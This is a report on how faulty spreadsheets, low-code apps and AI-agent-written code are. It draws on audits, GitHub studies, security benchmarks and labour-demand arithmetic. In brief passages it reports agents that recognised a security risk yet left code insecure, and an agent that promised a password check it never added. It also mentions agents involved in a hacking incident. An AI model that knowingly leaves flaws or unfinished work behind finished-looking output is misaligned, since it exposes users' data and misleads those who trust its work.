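*Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008) reports a second audit, in which the auditors could question the people who had built the spreadsheets. It covered 25 spreadsheets, five from each of five organisations. The auditors raised 381 issues, but after discussing them with the developers they classed only 117 as errors, 70 of which changed a number. Because most of the issues were not classed as errors, the 6.9 per cent figure for the project-finance models looks even less reliable as an error rate.

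The errors were also unevenly spread. Two spreadsheets from one organisation contained 66 of the 117 errors, while nine of the 25 spreadsheets had none. All five spreadsheets from a small consulting company were free of errors. The auditors associated this with the company's highly educated staff and demanding culture. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008) suggests that the company must have had a rigorous development process, because the only known way to remove errors systematically was for several people to check every cell repeatedly.

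The table shows how the results vary with the definition of an error and the choice of spreadsheets.

| Audit | Spreadsheets | What counted as an error | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| British tax authority, 1992 | 273 | Mistakes that meant more tax was due | 11% |
| Coopers & Lybrand, 1997 | 23 | A result off by at least 5% | 91% |
| Powell and colleagues, first audit | 50 | Wrong formulas or data, and numbers typed into formulas | 94% |
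| Powell and colleagues, second audit | 25 | Errors confirmed after talking to the developer | 64% |
| Powell and colleagues, second audit | 25 | Confirmed errors that changed a number | 44% |

Different definitions of an error can't explain all of the variation. Coopers & Lybrand used a stricter definition than Powell and colleagues did in their second audit, but found errors in a much larger share of spreadsheets. The spreadsheets it audited may have been more complicated, or its clients may have had reason to worry about them.

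### Did the errors matter?

In the second audit, 47 of the 117 errors had no effect on any number, often because a formula referred to the wrong cell but the right cell contained the same value. Powell and colleagues could calculate the effect of another 66 as a percentage, and for 47 of those it was less than 10 per cent. But four errors changed a result by more than 100 per cent, and the largest came to more than $110 million.

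The most important spreadsheets were not the most accurate. A medical practice's staff rota had almost no errors, though a mistake would only have given someone an inconvenient shift. A large financial firm calculated tax liabilities in the billions with spreadsheets that were hard to understand and prone to error.

There is little other evidence on how often errors are serious. Two professional spreadsheet auditors independently gave Panko figures suggesting that about 5 per cent of spreadsheets contain what one of them called a "show stopper". There are also many stories of costly mistakes. One school lost £30,000 because someone had entered numbers in its budget spreadsheet as text, which Excel treats as zero when it adds up a column. Such stories don't show how common these mistakes are, because people create hundreds of millions of spreadsheets a year and even rare mistakes would produce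 many stories.

For *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making* (2005), Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann sought a less selective sample. They interviewed 45 executives, managers and analysts whom they had no particular reason to suspect of having spreadsheet problems. All but one had come across errors, and most could describe a case that had led directly to a loss or a bad decision. One large non-profit had relied for several years on a faulty worksheet that affected contracts worth about $10 million.

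Of the 44 interviewees who gave a clear answer, 25 thought spreadsheet errors were a significant threat to decisions. Ten used spreadsheets to inform decisions but were not particularly worried, and the other nine did not use them very directly for decisions. The interviewees were mostly personal contacts or people those contacts had recommended, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

Those who weren't worried tended to trust human judgement. They saw the spreadsheet as one source of information among several, and expected to notice if a figure was badly wrong. Almost everyone used what Caulkins and colleagues call a "sniff test", a quick look at whether the final figures seem reasonable. Only 13 per cent tried their spreadsheets on test cases. Many sniff tests had missed a mistake worth several million dollars, which one analyst discovered by "dumb, blind luck" on the night of a presentation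 to the board. A formula that referred to a blank cell had removed a large part of the analysis.

Judgement also gives less protection when a spreadsheet's output is used directly, as when it generates bills automatically. If the payroll clerk's formula is wrong, people get the wrong pay unless somebody notices. At least eight interviewees described important spreadsheets that got less checking than others, for example because the contents were confidential or the decision was urgent.

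### Did controls reduce errors?

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act required American public companies to report on their internal financial controls, which gave them a strong reason to control their spreadsheets. There is no good evidence that the Act lowered spreadsheet error rates. Nobody seems to have measured them before and after it, and many companies adopted few of the controls one would expect.

Coster, Leon and colleagues (2011), in *Controls over Spreadsheets for Financial Reporting in Practice*, surveyed 38 public companies that were working on compliance with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Of the 24 that said whether they had a policy specifically for spreadsheets, 21 had none. Of the 31 that answered a question about developing new spreadsheets, 27 had no formal procedure for it. Five of the 24 that answered a question about internal reviews said these had found errors in their financial statements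 related to spreadsheet errors.

The most common control was to keep files in folders with limited access, which 77 per cent of companies did. That can stop an unauthorised person from changing a formula, but it doesn't help if the formula was wrong to begin with. A formal review could help, and 58 per cent had one. However, 30 per cent of companies said their reviewers had little or no experience of the spreadsheet's subject. Such a reviewer might notice that the clerk's formula refers to the wrong column, but not that it applies last year's overtime rules.

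Experiments are better evidence of which measures reduce errors. In one that Panko lists, people building a spreadsheet alone got 4.6 per cent of cells wrong, while groups of three got 1 per cent wrong. In another, which Powell and colleagues describe, people made an average of 6.4 errors without guidance and between 4.2 and 4.6 after advice on planning, simpler formulas or testing. Teaching people a formal design method reduced errors in the links between worksheets from 10 to 7 per cent, but a follow-up found no effect on other types of error.

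Auditing software is useful but can't replace a person reading the spreadsheet. Powell and colleagues found that the automatic tests in one commercial product missed 64 per cent of the error cells they eventually identified, and that 90 per cent of its warnings were false alarms. The product's maps of each worksheet were more helpful, because cells that broke a pattern stood out.

Panko argues that only inspection by a team has proved effective against errors, and expects that proper testing would take 20 to 40 per cent of the resources for developing a spreadsheet. Few people would put that much work into testing a budget they will use once, but it makes more sense for a payroll spreadsheet that many branches share.

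### Visual Basic and low-code applications

The spreadsheet audits provide little evidence about errors in Visual Basic, even the version inside Excel. For their second audit, Powell and colleagues asked for spreadsheets without complex Visual Basic code. People make mistakes at similar rates in many kinds of programming, so end users probably got a few per cent of their lines wrong in Visual Basic too. That estimate doesn't show how many mistakes remained once people were using the programs.

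Low-code tools should prevent some mistakes, because a user who fills in a form can't make an error in the query that the form produces. But *Neurosymbolic Repair for Low-Code Formula Languages* (2022) points out that most non-trivial low-code applications still require users to write formulas. It gives examples of faulty formulas from help forums for Excel and for Power Apps, Microsoft's low-code tool, along with the unhelpful error messages they produced. A formula that runs but gives the wrong answer is less likely to appear on a forum, because its user may not notice that anything is wrong.

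Alamin, Malakar and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Developer Discussions on Low-Code Software Development Challenges*, examined about 5,000 posts about nine low-code tools on the programming forum Stack Overflow. Automated testing was among the difficulties people described. That suggests testing is a weak point in low-code tools too, but forum posts can't show what share of applications are faulty. There is also little research on low-code security outside the vendors' own publications, according to *Securely extending and running low-code applications with C#* (2023).

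Low-code tools also change how errors spread. Many applications share code written by the vendor's professional programmers, so a fault in that code can affect all of them, like a mistake in a spreadsheet formula copied down a column. But the vendor has the resources to test the shared code thoroughly and may be able to correct it for everyone at once. To find out whether users end up with fewer errors overall, researchers could give the same problem to people using a spreadsheet and people using a low-code tool.

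## How faulty is the software that coding agents write?

In the earlier waves, amateurs and professionals made mistakes at about the same rate, but professionals found and fixed most of theirs. If coding agents follow that pattern, they should make about as many errors per line as people do. Total errors should grow with the amount of code, and most errors in programs that nobody checks should go unfixed.

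The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits this prediction fairly well. In open-source projects, agents' changes went wrong between about half and 1.6 times as often as people's, depending on the agent and on what the researchers counted. Of the audited applications that were already online and that AI had written almost entirely, 91 per cent had security flaws.

### More faults at a lower rate

The number of faults in a body of code is the number of lines multiplied by the faults per line. Suppose a team writes 10,000 lines a year with 2 faults per 1,000 lines, which makes 20 faults. With agents it writes five times as much code at half the rate:

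50,000 lines × 1 fault per 1,000 lines = 50 faults

The team now has 2.5 times as many faults, although each line is less likely to contain one. Agents raised the number of lines added by 30 per cent at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, so the number of faults per line would have had to fall by 23 per cent to keep the total number of faults the same.

The number of faults left in the software also depends on how many reviewers catch. If reviewers used to catch 70 per cent of the faults but catch only 40 per cent when they have five times as much code to read, the number that get through rises from 6 out of 20 to 30 out of 50.

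Real applications of different sizes show the same effect. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited 200 AI-written applications. Those with more than 20,000 lines had about a quarter as many security flaws per 1,000 lines as those with up to 5,000 (0.22 compared with 0.85), but nearly six times as many per application (12.4 compared with 2.1).

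### Agents' changes to open-source projects

The best comparisons with people come from GitHub, where both submit pull requests to the same projects. Researchers have used several signs that a change went wrong:

- Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later changes that fixed a merged one. They labelled a sample by hand and used an AI model to judge the rest.
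- Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for later commits that reversed work on the same file. He also searched the new code for risky patterns, such as passwords written into the program.
- *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) counted patches that could break other code.
- Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed the lines added to 182 projects to see who later changed them and why.
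- Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, looking for commits that introduced bugs.

| Study | Period | What went wrong | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Dec 2024 – June 2025 | Change needed a fix within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% |
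| Kraishan | Dec 2024 – July 2025 | Reversal within 90 days | Codex 6.1%, Devin 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Kraishan | Dec 2024 – July 2025 | Change contained a risky security pattern | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* | Before March 2026 | Patch could break other code | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| Xia and Miller | May 2025 – May 2026 | Bug fix changed the line within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Nov 2024 – Nov 2025 | Commit introduced a bug | Similar or slightly lower | – |

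These data identify the product but usually not the model behind it. Most of the agents ran on models from 2025, which are now several generations old.

The results that favour agents may partly reflect differences in the tasks and projects compared. People decide which tasks to give an agent and may keep the harder ones for themselves. In Kraishan's comparison of how often changes were reversed, at least 45 per cent of the Codex changes came from projects outside the human sample, and those projects may reverse fewer changes whoever wrote them.

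Two of the studies that compared agents and people within the same projects found that agents' work was repaired more often. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues estimate that the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' work as for people's (95 per cent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Xia and Miller found no significant difference in how often lines were later changed, but corrective changes were 49 per cent more frequent for agents' lines. An automatic scanner also gave 1.51 times as many severe security warnings per line for agents' code as for people's.

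Xia and Miller found some evidence that errors survive where nobody checks. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests that a project merged without review, people and agents reworked its agent-written code about 6 per cent more, relative to its human-written code.

Part of the disagreement between studies comes from their methods. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses suggested that Devin's code needed changing sooner than human code. When they allowed for the fact that a single commit can rewrite thousands of lines in one project, only 3 of the 22 did. For agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly Copilot, almost no analysis found that the agents' code needed changing sooner than human code.

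Rahman and colleagues also found that Xia and Miller's result on corrective changes depends on how one decides which later changes were corrections. So there is no good evidence of a large difference between these agents and people, though a moderately higher rate for agents is quite possible.

Few researchers have measured the total number of faults in a project rather than the fault rate. The closest evidence comes from *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), which found that automatic warnings and code complexity rose after projects adopted agents. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) puts the increases at roughly 18 per cent for warnings and 39 per cent for complexity. The increase in warnings could mean that the code got worse or just that there was more of it.

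### Acceptance by maintainers

Maintainers, the people who run a project, accept changes from agents somewhat less often than changes from people. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that they accepted 76.8 per cent of about 31,000 pull requests from agents and 82.8 per cent of about 6,000 from people.

The choice of projects can reverse this result. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined code for setting up servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4 per cent of the changes from agents whose involvement was not disclosed and 78.9 per cent of the changes from people. Within the same project, however, these agents' changes were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged than people's. For agents whose involvement was disclosed, the gap was 10.4 points, which could reflect either worse changes or stricter reviewers.

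Merge rates also depend on who has permission to merge. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared changes reviewed by the same maintainers and found that somebody other than the author approved 35 per cent of agents' changes and 53 per cent of people's. But at one company, Airbyte, reviewers approved 43 per cent of agents' changes and 10 per cent of people's. People there still got nearly all their changes in, because they could merge their own work without approval.

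An experiment by the AI evaluation group METR avoids this problem. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers judged 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that open-source projects had already accepted, without knowing which were which. The AI patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives AI models real problems from these projects and checks their solutions with automatic tests. The maintainers approved only 68 per cent of the human patches. Even after adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

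Some of the rejected patches had poor style, but others broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the problem. The newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and try again.

### Security tests of newer models

In a more recent study of security, *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2026 on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. In each task, they removed the function, file or larger part of a program that contained the faulty code, and asked an agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack on it succeeded.

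The code worked in 74 to 91 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5, the best performer, wrote code that both worked and resisted the attack in only 25.1 per cent of tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24.7 per cent.

The benchmark shows that a program can pass every test of its ordinary functions and still be easy to attack. Its figures don't show that agents write less secure code than people. Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases, and they chose only projects whose original code had failed the same security tests, so the original programmers would have scored zero.

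The agents did best when careful coding was enough to make the software secure. They succeeded in 34 per cent of attempts on tasks about memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list. They succeeded in less than 1 per cent on tasks about revealing private information, because the task descriptions didn't include who was allowed to see what. Similarly, the payroll clerk might ask for a website where employees can look up their payslips without mentioning that they must not see anyone else's.

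Asking for secure code in one added sentence raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7 to 46.2 per cent, but it made little difference to its results on the tasks about private information.

### Applications whose makers don't read the code

Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 open-source applications built with Claude Code or Lovable, in which AI had written at least 90 per cent of the code. The median application had about 8,300 lines and took eight days to build. The researchers picked 200 web applications at random from those already online. AI agents searched these applications for flaws, and two people with security expertise confirmed each flaw.

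The researchers found 1,186 flaws in the 200 applications and rated about two-thirds of them high or critical. At least one flaw turned up in 182 of the applications. There was only about one flaw per 2,400 lines, but the programs were long. As with spreadsheets, even a low error rate leaves most large programs with at least one error.

The audit had no matching sample of applications written by human programmers, so it can't show that AI made these applications less secure. Some of the makers could presumably read code, and the sample probably covers several generations of models. The audit does show that people put applications online with serious flaws they hadn't found.

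More than half of the flaws broke a security rule that the application needed but nobody had stated. Others came from unfinished work. In one application, the AI left a note to add a password check later but never added it, so anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that user.

An official vulnerability record from 2025, CVE-2025-48757, describes a flaw in sites made with Lovable. The sites kept their data in online databases, which need rules about which rows each visitor may read. These rules were too weak, so attackers could get other people's data without logging in. The record lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. A maker who tested such a site by clicking through it would probably have missed the flaw, because the pages could look exactly as intended.

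There is less evidence about how well people who can't read code find such faults. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, including people who could not code, novices and professionals. All three groups were similarly aware of the risks, but their ability to check and debug the results depended on experience. Forrester describes "accidental developers", such as an employee who asked an AI tool for help in Excel and didn't realise it was writing Python. The accidental developers its analyst spoke to rarely reviewed the code, and those who had it tested often used the same AI that had written it.

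*FlowCheck* (2026) tested three AI systems by building four small applications with each, using the same scripted requests to add and change features. It found 23 distinct failures, and every system had at least one, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Lovable.

People who can code can fix such failures by hand, whereas the payroll clerk could only describe the problem to the AI again. In *Towards Effective Generation of Interactive Visualizations with Vibe Coding*, Zeng, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 78 computer science students to build interactive charts over a week. When the students used AI to modify existing code, 59 per cent of them had to change between 10 and 30 per cent of the code by hand.

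### How agents' errors differ from earlier ones

People rarely tested their spreadsheets, whereas agents routinely run tests and repair what fails. Agents also do much of the later repair work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that when an agent's merged changes needed fixing, the same agent made about 70 per cent of the fixes.

But an agent's tests cover only the problems it thought of. In one of the tasks set by Wu and colleagues, the model Kimi K3 rewrote the part of a program that imports uploaded files. It wrote 27 checks, found and fixed a fault in the handling of damaged files, and expanded the set to 33 checks. The code passed all 14 hidden tests of its functions but failed all four security tests, because it carried out instructions that an attacker could hide in an uploaded file.

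Some faults appear only in real use. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a company system whose first version was a program of about 241,000 lines, built with Replit's agent. Many of that version's defects appeared only when it had real data and a realistic number of users.

Millions of people now get their code from a few models, so the same mistake can appear in many unrelated programs. When clerks at different firms wrote their own overtime formulas, they were unlikely to all make the same mistake. But *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), a study of 1,000 leading GitHub projects from 2022 to 2025, found nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects.

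Different models share weaknesses too. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, no model produced working, secure code for 252 of the 450 tasks, or 56 per cent. If the six models had failed independently, each at its own average rate, that would have happened in only about 24 per cent of tasks:

0.749 × 0.753 × 0.787 × 0.780 × 0.820 × 0.836 ≈ 0.24

Some of the overlap is due to certain tasks being harder for both people and models. But the models also learn from much of the same public code. The security experts who examined failed attempts found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability.

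Mistakes can also spread within a project. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents can write much less secure code when the existing code is insecure, because they follow its patterns.

Shared faults don't necessarily raise the average number of faults per program, but they make the damage less predictable. An attacker who finds such a fault in one program can look for it in thousands of others. A low-code vendor can repair existing programs by correcting the code they share, but improving an AI model doesn't repair the programs it has already written.

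Finally, agents' output can look finished even when it does the wrong thing. One student in the study by Zeng and colleagues made a map of crime in New York that could show different periods. When the student switched from 2006–2024 to 2013–2014, the highest count fell from about 302,000 to 34,000, but the map hardly changed because the agent's code recalculated the colour scale for each period. The code did not crash or give an error message, but someone comparing the two maps would have concluded that crime was about as common in both periods.

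### Who clears up afterwards

Even a program that works for the person who made it can be a problem for their employer. *snobby about excel* (Davies, 2026) compares AI coding tools with spreadsheets, which IT departments call "end-user computing". An employee who needs an answer today can open Excel much faster than they can arrange a meeting with the team that runs the central system. But the firm needs its data to be consistent, secure and available to everyone. A bank is in trouble if it tracks large, complicated risks in a spreadsheet on somebody's desktop.

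Davies argues that Excel limits this problem to some extent. Once a spreadsheet becomes too large and complex to manage, its owner has to call in the IT department. With a coding agent, employees can keep building well past that point. The IT department may then inherit hundreds of separate applications that the firm relies on as if they were one system. Davies asks whether AI can clear up its own messes at a reasonable cost, and thinks the answer is "maybe".

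Agents might make software less faulty, because they can audit and repair code as well as write it, and they don't get bored. Lovable already has a tool that scans applications for security problems and can fix them automatically, according to *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025). *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that AI tools were the only reviewers of 58 per cent of the agent-written pull requests it studied that received any review.

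The audit by Deng and colleagues gives an idea of how well this can work. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws. The researchers merged duplicates with AI help, then another agent checked the remaining candidates and passed 1,287 to the human experts, who rejected only 101. Two security researchers who independently examined 20 of the applications found nothing that the agents had missed.

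The search took about 128 hours of computing and 2.85 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that AI models process), or about 40 minutes and 14 million tokens per application. That seems reasonable for anything important, though it doesn't include the experts' time.

Agents are less reliable at preventing flaws while they write. Deng and colleagues took 70 of the flaws they had found, restored each program to its earlier state and asked GPT-5.6 models to do the same job. They ran each version of the request three times. The table shows how often the mid-range model reintroduced the flaw.

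| Request | Flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Short, non-expert request | 26% |
| Asked the agent to review its changes | 24% |
| Gave the agent security guidance | 12% |
| Said the code should be ready for production | 11% |
| Gave detailed technical instructions | 46% |

A stronger model did no better than the mid-range one with the short request. Detailed instructions probably made things worse because the agent followed them too literally. In about a fifth of all the runs where the flaw came back, the agent had explicitly recognised the risk but left the code insecure.

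Firms would therefore do better to run a separate audit than to ask an agent to check its own work as it goes. Using more than one model should help. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, at least one of the six models succeeded on 44 per cent of tasks, while the best single model succeeded on 25 per cent. Somebody at the firm still has to tell the auditing agent the rules, such as whether a branch manager may see everyone's pay or only their own staff's.

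## Where does the comparison fail for agents that work on their own?

In every earlier wave, a person operated the tool, so each new program took somebody's time. A coding agent can do the whole job. This difference is the most likely to make a forecast based on those waves wrong, because growing demand for software protects jobs only while each new program needs people's work. Most commercial software still requires a lot of human work.

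Other differences affect errors more than jobs, and some partly offset one another. The table shows how each would change a forecast based only on the earlier waves.

| Difference | Software jobs | Errors | Who makes software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take a goal and work alone | Fewer | Unclear | More people outside the profession |
| They can write almost any program | Fewer | More, because amateurs attempt larger programs | More people outside the profession |
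| They improve quickly | Changes come sooner | Fewer per line | Changes come sooner |
| Professionals adopted them early | Fewer | Fewer | Smaller shift away from professionals |
| Often nobody reads the code | Slightly more, to check it | More go unnoticed | Little change |
| They act on live systems | Slightly more, to supervise | No more common, but costlier | Smaller shift, if firms restrict amateurs |
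| They help to build their successors | Changes come sooner still | Fewer per line | Changes come sooner still |

### A worker instead of a tool

A spreadsheet does nothing until somebody types into it. A payroll clerk who needed three spreadsheets had to build all three, so an office could make only as many programs as its staff had time for. An agent works while the clerk does something else. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of late 2026, describes runs that last for days and a lead agent that can coordinate more than a thousand others.

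*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents do whole jobs. It uses 240 projects that human professionals, most of them freelancers, had already completed. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

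In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Part of the increase came from bigger budgets and better set-ups. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes the July 2026 round, in which Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1 per cent. Its budget was up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. A second agent played a demanding client and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the money ran out. The source of the improvement doesn't matter to an employer, but $150 is not much less than the $200 that the median project cost.

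To see what these scores mean for people's working time, suppose that a project takes a person 11.5 hours and that checking an agent's version takes one hour. If the agent's version isn't good enough, the person starts again from scratch. With a success rate of *s*, the average project then takes

1 + (1 − *s*) × 11.5 hours

At 2.5 per cent that comes to 12.2 hours, so it would have been quicker not to use the agent. At 41.3 per cent it comes to 7.8 hours, a saving of about a third. At 95 per cent it would be 1.6 hours, most of it checking. On these assumptions, agents went from wasting people's time to saving it in 13 months, but they were still far from making people unnecessary.

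Software is only part of the index, which also covers other remote work such as design, architecture and video. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end development (the parts of a program that run on servers) and projects that require dealing with people. They also gave agents a complete brief, which somebody in an ordinary office would have to write first.

Results from one workplace are less impressive. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular tasks from their research organisation, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best models earned 65 per cent of the marks on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two newer ones named in the title, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

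### Almost any program, and rapid gains

Each earlier tool suited certain kinds of program, and users who needed something else called a professional. This helps explain why professionals continued to build the large, complicated applications.

Agents have no such obvious limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay on the pace of AI progress, lists a web browser, a C compiler and a version of a very large game for another system among the programs agents have written. Each would take a person weeks or months. These tasks were unusually well specified, and most business software isn't. Still, amateurs can now attempt programs that only professionals could write before, which should reduce professional work and increase the number of faults. In *Citizens Build, Agents Execute, Experts Govern*, Laycock (2026), the chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes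 executives who proudly report building an app over the weekend. He warns that this is very different from building software for a large company.

The earlier tools also changed slowly, so offices had years to learn what each one was good for. Lotus 1-2-3 arrived about four years after VisiCalc, and Excel users could not define new functions in the formula language until 2020.

METR tracks a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data from early 2026, found that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. At the faster rate, they double about every three and a half months. The analysis predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

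Agents are improving so fast that the timing of the earlier waves is a poor guide. Bookkeepers had two decades to adjust before most of the job losses came, and developers may get much less. Measurements of agents' errors also go out of date quickly, and probably overstate the errors that current agents make.

### Who adopted the tools first

Accountants bought VisiCalc for themselves, and the departments at Apex hired their own APL programmers without asking the data-processing staff. Professionals would never have been asked to build most of what these people built, so they lost little work. Visual Basic was a partial exception, since many of its users were already programmers.

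Professional developers, by contrast, were among the first to use coding agents. The agents save them hours that firms already pay for, which makes job losses more likely than in the earlier waves. But professionals already have tests and reviews, so they should catch more of the agents' mistakes than a payroll clerk would. Because professionals adopted agents early, much of the new software still comes from people who were already making software.

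Their work shifts towards checking what agents write, however, which Thoughtworks calls "supervisory engineering".

### Unread code and live systems

A clerk who wrote an overtime formula in a spreadsheet understood it at the time and could explain it to a colleague. If an agent writes 8,000 lines and nobody reads them, no one may ever have understood the program. More of its errors will go unnoticed, and the next person to change it will have nobody to ask. Anyone can also click on a spreadsheet cell and see its formula, but this difference from agents matters less than it seems because people rarely inspected spreadsheets in detail.

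Most spreadsheets also only displayed a result, and a person decided what to do with it. If the clerk's formula gave a part-time cleaner $9,500 for the week, the clerk could notice the error before paying. An agent connected to the bank can make the payment itself. If the clerk's final check catches 60 per cent of errors, the average for reviewers in the spreadsheet experiments, removing it would let through two and a half times as many errors.

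Agents with access to live systems can also do more serious damage than a payroll mistake. METR has investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Firms may respond by paying people to approve what agents do, or by keeping amateurs' programs away from important systems. Either response would create some work for professionals.

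### Agents that help to build their successors

Coding agents help AI companies build better agents, whereas spreadsheets did little to help anyone write better spreadsheet software. The best evidence of how much agents help comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees.

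They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in computing power can't explain this. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is based mainly on Anthropic's version of an index of AI capabilities. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion because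 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more in three steps:

1. Models get better through more computing power for training and through better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they must do so perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double progress overall. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty.
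2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and only the work speeds up, methods improve in proportion to its square root. The work must therefore go 2² to 3² times as fast, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner, so they need an ever larger speed-up to maintain the faster pace. That raises the estimate to about 10.

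Making researchers ten times as fast would only double progress if computing power didn't grow any faster, which shows how much a bottleneck can matter. Cotra calls this result very uncertain, although Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. But Lorica notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Agents are difficult to forecast because they may change within the period of the forecast. Spreadsheets improved between 1979 and 1989 but still did the same job. The agents of 2028 could differ from today's more than today's differ from coding assistants. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

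### When growing demand stops protecting jobs

The effect of these differences on jobs comes down to a simple formula:

human work = software demanded × human hours per unit of software

When the human hours needed to produce a program of a given size and quality fall, demand for such programs must grow by the same factor to keep total human work constant. Bessen's figures imply that these hours fell by 60 per cent between 2003 and 2025, so demand had to grow by a factor of 2.5, and it grew by more. Demand would have to be 10 times as large after a fall of 90 per cent, and 1,000 times as large after a fall of 99.9 per cent.

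Cheaper software does increase demand, but the price can't fall below what it costs to run the agents. Suppose that a program used to take 100 hours of human work. Agents now do most of it, at a cost equal to two hours of a person's pay, and people still spend *h* hours. The price falls from 100 to *h* + 2. With an elasticity of 1.5, meaning that demand responds strongly to price, human work is

*h* × (100/(*h* + 2))^1.5

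| Human hours per unit | Price, in hours of pay | Software demanded | Human work, in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no agents) | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 50 | 52 | 2.7 | 133 |
| 10 | 12 | 24 | 241 |
| 4 | 6 | 68 | 272 |
| 1 | 3 | 192 | 192 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 329 | 33 |
| 0 | 2 | 354 | 0 |

Human work almost triples before it starts to fall. It peaks when hours per unit, *h*, fall to *k*/(*e* − 1), where *k* is the cost of the agents and *e* is the elasticity, which here gives 2/0.5 = 4 hours. If hours per unit halved every year, human work would grow for more than four years, so a developer who looked at employment in the fourth year would see a boom. Human work would be back where it started about three and a half years after the peak.

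The numbers are invented, and the turning point would probably come earlier in practice. The example assumes that people keep buying software until they have about 350 times as much as before. If they never wanted more than ten times as much, human work would drop below its original level once each unit took less than 10 hours.

Earlier tools never came close to this range for professional software. The department in the example, which spent 70 per cent of its time on maintenance, still needed 73 per cent of its original hours after a tenfold gain in writing new applications. Agents haven't reached this range at most companies either. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment or finished tasks after firms adopted agents, so human hours per finished task can't have fallen very much.

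### Do deciding and delivering resist automation?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human hours will stay well above zero however good agents become. They compare software development to a sandwich. The outer layers are deciding what to build and delivering the result, which includes testing, deploying and maintaining it. The middle layer is writing the code, and AI compresses it. In their view, the outer layers resist automation, and more capable AI alone won't change that.

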